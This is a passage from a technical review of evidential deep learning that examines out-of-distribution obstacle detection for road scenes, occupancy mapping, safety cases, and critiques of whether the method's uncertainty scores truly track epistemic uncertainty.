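The hand-built model labelled free and occupied cells "free" at the same rate, so that label carried no information. The evidential network applied it eight times as often to free cells as to occupied ones, and the softmax network 4.5 times as often. The evidential network thus made fewer dangerous mistakes, but it found only 20 per cent of the occupied cells, compared with 71 per cent for the softmax network. In hidden areas, the evidential network labelled about 90 per cent of cells "unknown", while the softmax network split the free cells almost evenly among "free", "occupied" and "unknown".

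Bauer and colleagues also tried a more cautious version, which ran the network repeatedly with dropout and kept a low percentile of the evidence. It marked 95 per cent of the visible occupied cells as unknown, too many to be of much use. They did not compare the networks at equal rates of unanswered cells, so a softmax network with a stricter threshold might have done as well as the evidential one. The experiment also did not test how well the method flags strange objects on the camera benchmarks, which have no radar.

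### Unknown obstacles in camera images

For road images, one option is to train a separate classifier to tell known pixels from unknown ones. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did this with outlier exposure, pasting COCO objects into Cityscapes images. A large pretrained vision network, DINOv2, turns each patch of 14 × 14 pixels into 1,024 features. A small EDL network then outputs α₀ for "known" and α₁ for "unknown". If x is the feature vector and both classes are equally common in training, Bayes' rule gives

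p(x | unknown) / p(x | known) = P(unknown | x) / P(known | x) = α₁ / α₀

The left side is the *likelihood ratio*, the best possible basis for deciding between two fully specified distributions. The classifier estimates it without modelling either distribution separately.

The alarm score is therefore α₁/α₀, not u. With hypothetical values, a familiar patch of road might get (α₀, α₁) = (50, 1) and a score of 0.02, while a patch resembling the pasted objects might get (1, 50) and a score of 50. A patch that resembles neither gets little evidence, so both parameters stay near 1 and the score is about 1. A threshold of 0.5 would flag this patch, but a threshold of 2 would not, even though u is near its maximum.

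Hölle and colleagues compared this network with an ordinary classifier that used the same features, architecture and outliers. The table gives AP and FPR95 in per cent and includes the best result among the 17 other detectors they list.

| Test set | Ordinary classifier | Evidential classifier | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 92.6 / 7.7 | 94.2 / 5.8 | 96.3 / 2.0 |
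| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 86.6 / 0.5 | 91.1 / 0.2 | 95.1 / 0.1 |
| Lost and Found | 73.7 / 6.6 | 80.9 / 1.2 | 89.3 / 0.7 |
| Road Anomaly | 91.3 / 5.9 | 93.0 / 4.8 | 96.4 / 4.3 |
| Fishyscapes Static | 92.9 / 1.2 | 95.4 / 0.5 | 98.0 / 0.0 |

The evidential version beat its non-evidential counterpart in every test, most clearly on Lost and Found, whose boxes and pallets differ from the pasted objects. This is good evidence that the EDL training helps, although the KL penalty alone might account for some of the gain. The method was competitive with other non-evidential detectors but never the best.

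Hölle and colleagues report the lowest average false-positive rate, 2.5 per cent, for their evidential detector, but the averages cover different test sets for different detectors. UNO, a non-evidential detector, has results on four of the five sets. On those four, the rates in the paper's table average 2.4 per cent for UNO and 2.8 per cent for the evidential detector, though UNO had more varied training data.

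A smaller experiment adds little to the case. *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2025) attached a two-class evidential output to RPL, an existing detector that also trains on COCO outliers. AP rose from 70.6 to 71.3 on Fishyscapes' Lost and Found images and fell from 96.9 to 96.3 on SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles.

Using u directly, with no outliers in training, is a harder test of the evidential idea. Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, with a new loss based on the Wasserstein distance. They argue that EDL's squared error pushes the network towards certainty even where there is little evidence. The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest total movement of probability between classes, weighted by how far apart the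 classes are, that turns one distribution into another. If all classes are a distance of 1 apart, the distance from the prediction to the correct label is 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class.

The argument for this loss is weaker than it looks, so the case for the method depends on the experiments. The distance, like the squared error, is smallest when the network is certain of the correct class. Brosch and colleagues also vary the distance's *order*, the power to which it raises each cost. This changes nothing when every cost is 0 or 1, although they expect higher orders to emphasise large mismatches.

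They trained two segmentation networks, SegFormer and DeepLabV3+, on Cityscapes. SegFormer gave only negative scores at about 12 per cent of pixels, which ReLU would have turned into zero evidence, so they replaced ReLU with softplus. They used DeepLabV3+ for the comparison with seven non-evidential scores, again reporting AP and FPR95.

| Test set | Evidential | Highest softmax probability | Baseline with the highest AP |
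|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 62.9 / 49.0 | 30.1 / 33.2 | 69.3 / 9.8 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 7.1 / 53.9 | 15.7 / 16.6 | 28.4 / 26.7 |
| Fishyscapes, Lost and Found | 18.0 / 44.3 | 5.6 / 40.5 | 32.9 / 8.7 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 57.9 / 51.7 | 28.0 / 72.1 | 42.8 / 56.4 |

The method did best on the anomaly track. On the obstacle track it came behind five of the seven baselines, although the paper's conclusion reports particularly clear gains there. The Lost and Found row shows why AP alone is not enough to judge an alarm. The evidential score ranked many obstacle pixels near the top, but catching 95 per cent of all obstacle pixels, including the harder ones, meant also flagging about half of the ordinary pixels.

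The result also depends heavily on the training settings. The Dice term in the loss rewards overlap between predicted and true regions. On Lost and Found, AP was 47.5 with a weight of 0.70 on this term, 62.9 with 0.75 and 27.4 with 0.80. Brosch and colleagues chose 0.75 after seeing results on these benchmarks. Ordinary segmentation also got worse. With this order of the distance, the overlap with the true Cityscapes regions, averaged over classes, fell from 80.1 per cent to at most 62.7 per cent. SegFormer lost only about 3.4 points.

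Some stronger detectors do not use outlier exposure. In the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, PixOOD, which measures how well DINOv2 features fit the known classes, has an AP of 88.9 on the obstacle track and 85.1 on Lost and Found. In the same survey, plain softmax entropy with DINOv2 features reached an AP of 42.7 on the obstacle track. Training the same kind of network to give high entropy on COCO outliers raised this to 81.5 but lowered ordinary segmentation performance by about two points. On these benchmarks, good features and outlier exposure seem to matter more than whether the score is evidential.

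### A Dempster–Shafer layer at every pixel

Tong's thesis applies the prototype classifier to every pixel of an image and uses Ω to flag unfamiliar pixels. Tong also trained versions with soft labels, which represent doubtful annotations, such as those at object edges, as belief functions.

For novelty detection, Tong trained on one of three collections of general scenes (Pascal VOC, MIT-scene Parsing and SIFT Flow), without outlier examples, and tested on unknown classes from the other two. Tong measured the share of pixels assigned to Ω at each tolerance for imprecise answers, and reports that the method improves segmentation by assigning sets of classes to ambiguous pixels and outliers. The tests did not include Fishyscapes, SegmentMeIfYouCan or Lost and Found, so how the method compares with the road detectors is unknown.

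The thesis also uses Dempster's rule to combine networks trained on different sets of classes, which standard EDL could not do in the same way because it has no masses on sets. Each network gets an extra answer, "anything else". If one network is trained on roads and cars and another on sheep and cows, then for a sheep on the road, the first might put 0.7 on "anything else", which in the joint frame means {sheep, cow}, and the second might put 0.6 on {sheep}. If both put their remaining mass on Ω, the combination has 0.6 on {sheep}, 0.28 on {sheep, cow} and 0.12 on Ω. Flagging an animal that neither network was trained on would still depend on the learned distances.

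### What a safety case can use

Before engineers deploy an autonomous system, they often write a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting a measurable requirement for the detector, such as a false-positive rate of X per cent at a detection rate of Y per cent, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". As evidence, a developer could cite, for example, a false-positive rate of 1.2 per cent at a 95 per cent detection rate (FPR95) on the Lost and Found dataset.

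Such a figure describes a detector's performance on a particular test set. The 1,709 obstacles in Lost and Found belong to only seven categories, so they provide much less evidence about new kinds of object than their number suggests. If a detector found all seven kinds, and these were a random sample of the kinds a car might meet, its miss rate on new kinds could still be as high as 35 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If it found all 31 kinds in the obstacle track, the limit would be 9 per cent. Even these limits are optimistic, because people chose the objects rather than sampling them at random.

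A detector that catches 95 per cent of obstacle pixels may find fewer than 95 per cent of obstacles, since one large object can cover more pixels than many small ones. Counts of whole objects are closer to what a safety case needs, because an engineer can see from them how many obstacles the system would have missed and how often it would have reacted to nothing. Ilyas and colleagues trained a non-evidential object detector on synthetic outliers and report that it found 474 of 557 obstacles in one road test, with 471 false detections.

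The detection threshold needs to be validated separately. Shoeb and colleagues note that SegmentMeIfYouCan picks the threshold for its object-level scores using ground-truth labels, which a deployed car does not have. A detector whose useful scores lie in a narrow range can do well in such a test but fail when its scores shift slightly.

An unfamiliar scene is not necessarily unsafe, and a familiar one can be dangerous. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings and should carry on normally under a black one. They also warn against treating accuracy as a guarantee, since a system that is right 99 per cent of the time may still fail often enough to cause serious accidents, and they recommend redundant monitoring.

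An alarm does not need a calibrated score, because it depends only on which inputs exceed the threshold. Squaring every u and the threshold would flag the same inputs and leave AUROC, AP and FPR95 unchanged. Hodge and colleagues treat a familiar/unfamiliar verdict as the minimum requirement and an uncertainty score as the ideal. An uncalibrated monitor can be useful if engineers measure its error rates on representative data and check them again whenever the camera, the network or the operating area changes.

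This reply doesn't apply to the occupancy grid, because Dempster's rule multiplies the ignorance masses themselves. Ten agreeing readings with u = 0.5 leave a mass of about 0.001 on Ω, and with u = 0.25 they leave about 0.000001. A planner that weighs the harm of braking against the harm of a collision also needs calibrated probabilities.

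## Whether evidential uncertainty means what it says

When a map combines readings by Dempster's rule, the result depends on the value of each u. An engineer who stops collecting data once u is low enough also relies on that value. Both uses require u to reflect how much the network still has to learn, which neither a good ranking nor calibrated class probabilities guarantees.

*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) shows that, in experiments with two outcomes, calibration can even conflict with representing ignorance accurately. Suppose a coin lands heads on its first toss. The observed frequency of heads is 1. As an estimate of the probability of heads, this is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment, but it makes heads certain after a single toss. Starting from a uniform Dirichlet gives heads a probability of 2/3 instead.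 After five heads in ten tosses, the distribution is Dir(6, 6), with u = 0.17, and after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses it is Dir(501, 501), with u = 0.002. If EDL's u measures epistemic uncertainty, it should fall in a similar way as data accumulate.

### A target that does not depend on sample size

The main critique of EDL is that epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data grow, but EDL's loss compares a second-order distribution with single labels, and the output that minimises this loss does not depend on the number of labels. If this is right, u does not measure epistemic uncertainty, at least on familiar inputs.

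The claim about sample size follows because the loss is a sum in which each training example contributes one error term and one penalty. For any given output, the total loss over 1,000 tosses with 500 heads is exactly 100 times the total over ten tosses with five heads, so the same output minimises both. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) trace this to the prior. Bayesian learning has one prior for the whole data set, and its influence fades as data accumulate, whereas EDL in effect applies a prior to every training example.

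Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out the best output exactly for the most common losses, which score the logarithm of the correct class's probability. It is

Dir(1 + p/λ)

where p is the list of true class probabilities and λ the weight of the penalty that pulls the output towards the flat Dirichlet. For a fair coin, λ = 0.01 gives Dir(51, 51) and u = 0.02, as if someone had tossed the coin 100 times. With λ = 0.001 the result is Dir(501, 501) and u = 0.002. The real number of tosses makes no difference.

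Setting λ to one divided by the number of tosses would give the correct Bayesian answer for the coin. Bengs and colleagues consider letting λ fall as the sample grows, but object that the uncertainty would still come from outside the learner. With images, a single λ also cannot reflect how the number of relevant training examples differs from one input to the next.

The formula also links u to the class probabilities. With K classes,

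u = Kλ/(1 + Kλ)

expected probability of class k = (1 − u)·p_k + u/K

So u is the same for every familiar input, however ambiguous. With ten classes and λ = 0.1, u is 0.5, and a class that is certain to be correct gets a probability of only 0.55. Lowering λ corrects the probabilities, but it also moves u towards zero.

All this describes an ideal network that reaches the minimum at every familiar input. The theorem does not determine u for unfamiliar inputs, so u could still detect them well.

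### What masking changes

The squared-error loss of 2018 has no such closed form. Shen and colleagues show that its target is also fixed, but they write its penalty without masking, the step that resets the correct class's α to 1. The argument about adding up losses still holds with masking, since the masked penalty also enters once per example, but u changes a good deal. The table gives the u that minimises each loss for three coins. These values hold for any number of tosses with the stated share of heads.

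| Share of heads | Log loss, λ = 0.01 | 2018 loss, λ = 0.01 | 2018 loss, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 100% | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

If the coin always lands heads, the masked penalty never applies to the evidence for heads, so more evidence always lowers the loss and u falls to zero. With a fair coin, each side is the wrong answer half the time, so the penalty limits the evidence for both. The best output is about Dir(25, 25) at λ = 0.01, where the unmasked squared-error loss would give about Dir(50, 50). At λ = 1, the full weight used in 2018, it is about Dir(1.12, 1.12). The output of a network trained on a million fair tosses would then indicate almost total ignorance, even though the network had learned the coin's probabilities perfectly.

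At that weight, u mostly measures aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the labels. At λ = 0.01 it does not do so consistently, because the fair coin gets a lower u than the biased one. Bengs and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. Concentrating the distribution has little benefit when the coin is fair, so they suggest reading a flat output as "knowing the prediction does not matter".

### The proofs and their scope

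Bengs and colleagues set two requirements for a loss that trains second-order predictions. Uncertainty should fall on average as the sample grows, and in the limit all the mass should settle on the true probabilities. They proved that a loss without a penalty fails, because it is lowest when the prediction is completely certain, even with little data. With squared error or log loss, the average loss over a spread of predictions is never lower than the loss of their mean.

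They also argued that too heavy a penalty leaves uncertainty in the limit and that too light a penalty again produces immediate certainty. Shen and colleagues found that both proofs wrongly set the differential entropy of a point mass to 0. The correct value is −∞, which makes the penalty on complete certainty infinite, so the optimum keeps some spread however small λ is. This refutes the claim about light penalties but extends the claim about heavy ones to every positive λ, so the loss still fails the second requirement.

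In the 2022 paper's simulation, uncertainty falls steadily as the sample grows, so the simulation doesn't demonstrate that uncertainty is independent of sample size. Settings with the same ratio of sample size to λ give nearly the same result. For a fair coin, the entropy is 8.189 with 100 tosses and λ = 1, and 8.190 with 1,000 tosses and λ = 10. One would expect this if the code applied the penalty once to the whole data set.

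Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) concluded that there seems to be no second-order version of a *proper scoring rule*, a loss under which forecasters do best by reporting the probabilities they believe. This is because a label carries information only about the mean of a belief. A forecaster who holds Dir(2, 2) and one who holds Dir(200, 200) both expect heads half the time, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. No loss on labels can therefore make each of them prefer their own distribution.

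Shen and colleagues object that this result has limited scope, because EDL methods in practice minimise a divergence between the output and a target distribution. The objection is sound when the target does not come from the label but from another source, such as an ensemble. It is much weaker for standard EDL, where the target for each training example is a function of the label.

### Comparison with retrained networks

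Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared EDL with a reference measure of epistemic uncertainty. The reference is how much an ordinary network's prediction for a given input varies when the network is retrained many times, each time on a newly drawn training set of the same size.

Measuring this spread requires a known source of data, so they simulated one. Each input was a number between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of the positive class varied smoothly between 0.5 and 0.9. They drew 100 training sets at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000 examples), trained a small network on each, and compared the spread with the output of an EDL network of the same design. They used the log loss rather than the 2018 loss.

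Without a penalty, EDL's 95 per cent bands shrank to almost nothing around the mean prediction. With λ = 0.01 they widened but still differed substantially from the reference, especially between 0.5 and 1, where there were no training data. Jürgens and colleagues tried six values of λ from 0 to 0.5, and none brought the two distributions close. They describe λ as fixing an "uncertainty budget" for the training set. The network can distribute this total among inputs, but the data do not determine its size.

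Retrained networks can all make the same mistake, particularly far from the data, and their spread would not reveal it. Jürgens and colleagues therefore don't treat their reference, which is based on such networks, as the ground truth. Still, EDL failed to match it even on a problem with one input and two classes.

Some evidential methods use a loss that scores only the mean prediction, which leaves the spread undetermined, like the mass function hidden in logistic regression. In the same study, training runs on identical data could give very different uncertainties. Evidential regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, has a similar problem. Its network outputs a distribution over the mean and variance of a bell curve. With one shape parameter fixed at 2, the estimated noise variance is β and the epistemic variance is β/ν, but the main term of the loss depends only on β(1 +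 ν)/ν. The pairs ν = 1, β = 1 and ν = 10, β = 1.82 therefore fit any data equally well, yet the epistemic variance is 1 for the first pair and 0.18 for the second.

A penalty is needed to separate solutions that otherwise score equally. According to Shen and colleagues, Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin showed in 2023 that the optimum of the full objective is a degenerate distribution. The method therefore probably works in practice because of how the optimisation happens to run.

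### Tests on images

Shen and colleagues' experiments centre on two relatives of EDL. *Prior Networks*, which Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales introduced in 2018, train on both familiar and foreign examples, with a sharp Dirichlet as the target for familiar inputs and a flat one for foreign inputs. *Posterior Networks*, which Bertrand Charpentier and colleagues introduced in 2020, need no foreign examples. For each class, they estimate the density of its training examples around an input's features and multiply it by the number of examples in the class to get evidence. Shen and colleagues proved that Posterior Networks and the later version of Prior Networks have the same fixed target for familiar inputs.

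As they trained these methods on more data, accuracy rose but average epistemic uncertainty on the test set stayed almost constant. They also varied λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and found that smaller values were better for detecting foreign or corrupted images, which they tested on four sets. By the formula above, u for a familiar image would be about 0.5 at the top of this range and 0.001 at the bottom, so detection was best where u for familiar images was closest to zero.

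Shen and colleagues compare EDL to an *energy-based detector*, which sums the exponentials of an ordinary classifier's scores and is trained to make that sum large for familiar inputs and small for unfamiliar ones. EDL uses S, the sum of the Dirichlet parameters, in the same way. To test the comparison, they replaced the original losses with the squared difference between the logarithms of the output and its target. Detection was about as good as before, which suggests that the Dirichlet formulation contributes little to it.

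How well the uncertainty scores detected unfamiliar images varied with the training set. With the 2018 loss, AUROC averaged 92.9 per cent over the four sets for networks trained on CIFAR-10 but 66.9 per cent for networks trained on CIFAR-100, where corrupted images scored 50.5 per cent, about the same as guessing. Estimating density did not reliably help. When Shen and colleagues gave a Posterior Network a two-dimensional feature space so that they could plot it, the network mapped unfamiliar images to the same region as familiar ones. This weakness of learned distances also affects the deep prototype classifier.

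### Ranking, and imitating an ensemble

Defenders of EDL can argue that u is still a useful heuristic for raising an alarm, which only requires ranking inputs by uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues accept this for out-of-distribution detection, where they suspect that EDL's scores act as estimates of density in feature space. But the argument does not justify comparing u between networks with different λ, or stopping data collection when u falls below a threshold, because both depend on the values of u and not only on the ranking.

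A more ambitious reply is to give the network a better target through *distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate the spread of many networks' predictions. Shen and colleagues trained 100 ordinary networks, each on a random 80 per cent of the data, then fitted a single Dirichlet network to their predictions. The Dirichlet network's epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew. Prediction takes one pass through one network, but training takes far more computation.

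On CIFAR-10, this bootstrap distillation averaged an AUROC of 94.9 per cent, two points above the 2018 loss but only half a point above Belief Matching, an EDL method that uses the log loss. Shen and colleagues report a clearer advantage on CIFAR-100.

The size of the resulting uncertainty still needs checking, because subsets of 80 per cent overlap heavily and so vary less than fresh data sets would. For an estimate as simple as a coin's frequency of heads, the standard deviation across such subsets is about half that across fresh samples of the full size. The single network also learns to imitate the others only on training images, so its behaviour on other kinds of image is again extrapolation.

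### Recent repairs and calibration tests

Two later methods need little computation to train. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* repeated the test on increasing amounts of data, from 500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Uncertainty fell steadily with more data under its more general distribution, but showed no consistent trend under standard EDL. The method was also better at separating CIFAR-10 from photographs of house numbers, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 91.2 per cent, against 79.1 for EDL.

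The third property requires this fall in uncertainty, but the fall does not show that the amounts of uncertainty are right. The method's loss is still a sum over labelled examples, with no term that penalises excessive concentration. The trend must therefore come from the network's design and training, such as limits on the size of its weights. The paper acknowledges that the method relies on external regularisation to control epistemic uncertainty.

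Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, instead remove the masking, so the penalty also limits evidence for the correct class. They also cap the evidence by computing it from the angle between an image's features and a learned prototype for each class. For distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, their method's AUROC was 93.6 per cent, compared with 80.4 for EDL, and its false-positive rate at 95 per cent detection was 19.1 per cent, compared with 90.5. When the foreign images came from CIFAR-100, its false-positive rate was 65.6 per cent, worse than the 57.7 of Re-EDL, the stripped-down version by Chen and colleagues.

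The largest gains came on medical images. For a network trained on blood cells, EDL's AUROC on three kinds of foreign tissue and organ images ranged from 15 to 43 per cent, so it usually gave the foreign image lower uncertainty than the blood cell image. Tang and colleagues' method scored between 72 and 77 per cent. All these tests measure how well a method ranks inputs by uncertainty. Without masking, the loss has the form that Shen and colleagues analysed, so its target for familiar inputs should still not depend on sample size.

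*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a direct test of a model's uncertainty. The test groups all inputs for which the model outputs the same second-order distribution and measures how often the positive class occurs among them. The model is *epistemically calibrated* if its reported variance equals the average squared distance between predictions drawn from that distribution and the true frequency of the positive class.

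This condition tests less than it seems to, because for any distribution

average squared distance = variance + (true frequency − mean prediction)²

The variance appears on both sides of Hoarau's condition and cancels, so the condition only requires the mean prediction to be right. For a fair coin, Dir(2, 2) and Dir(200, 200) both pass, so the test cannot show whether a spread is too wide or too narrow. It is still a finer check on class probabilities than ordinary calibration, because it separately evaluates inputs with the same mean but different spreads.

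On CIFAR-10, dropout and a close variant did well on this measure. Random forests did worst among the methods that Hoarau considers suited to it. Hoarau did not test EDL. The three "illustrative" methods, which include Denœux's 1995 nearest-neighbour rule, all scored poorly. But Hoarau drew their predictions from a normal distribution that is not part of the methods, so their scores provide little evidence about Denœux's ignorance mass.

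Grefsrud and colleagues examined calibration and ignorance separately on three synthetic two-class data sets. They compared EDL with dropout, two kinds of ensemble, and two Bayesian methods that do not use deep networks. All six gave reasonably well-calibrated class probabilities, but none of the deep-learning methods, including EDL, consistently gave higher uncertainty where training data were missing.
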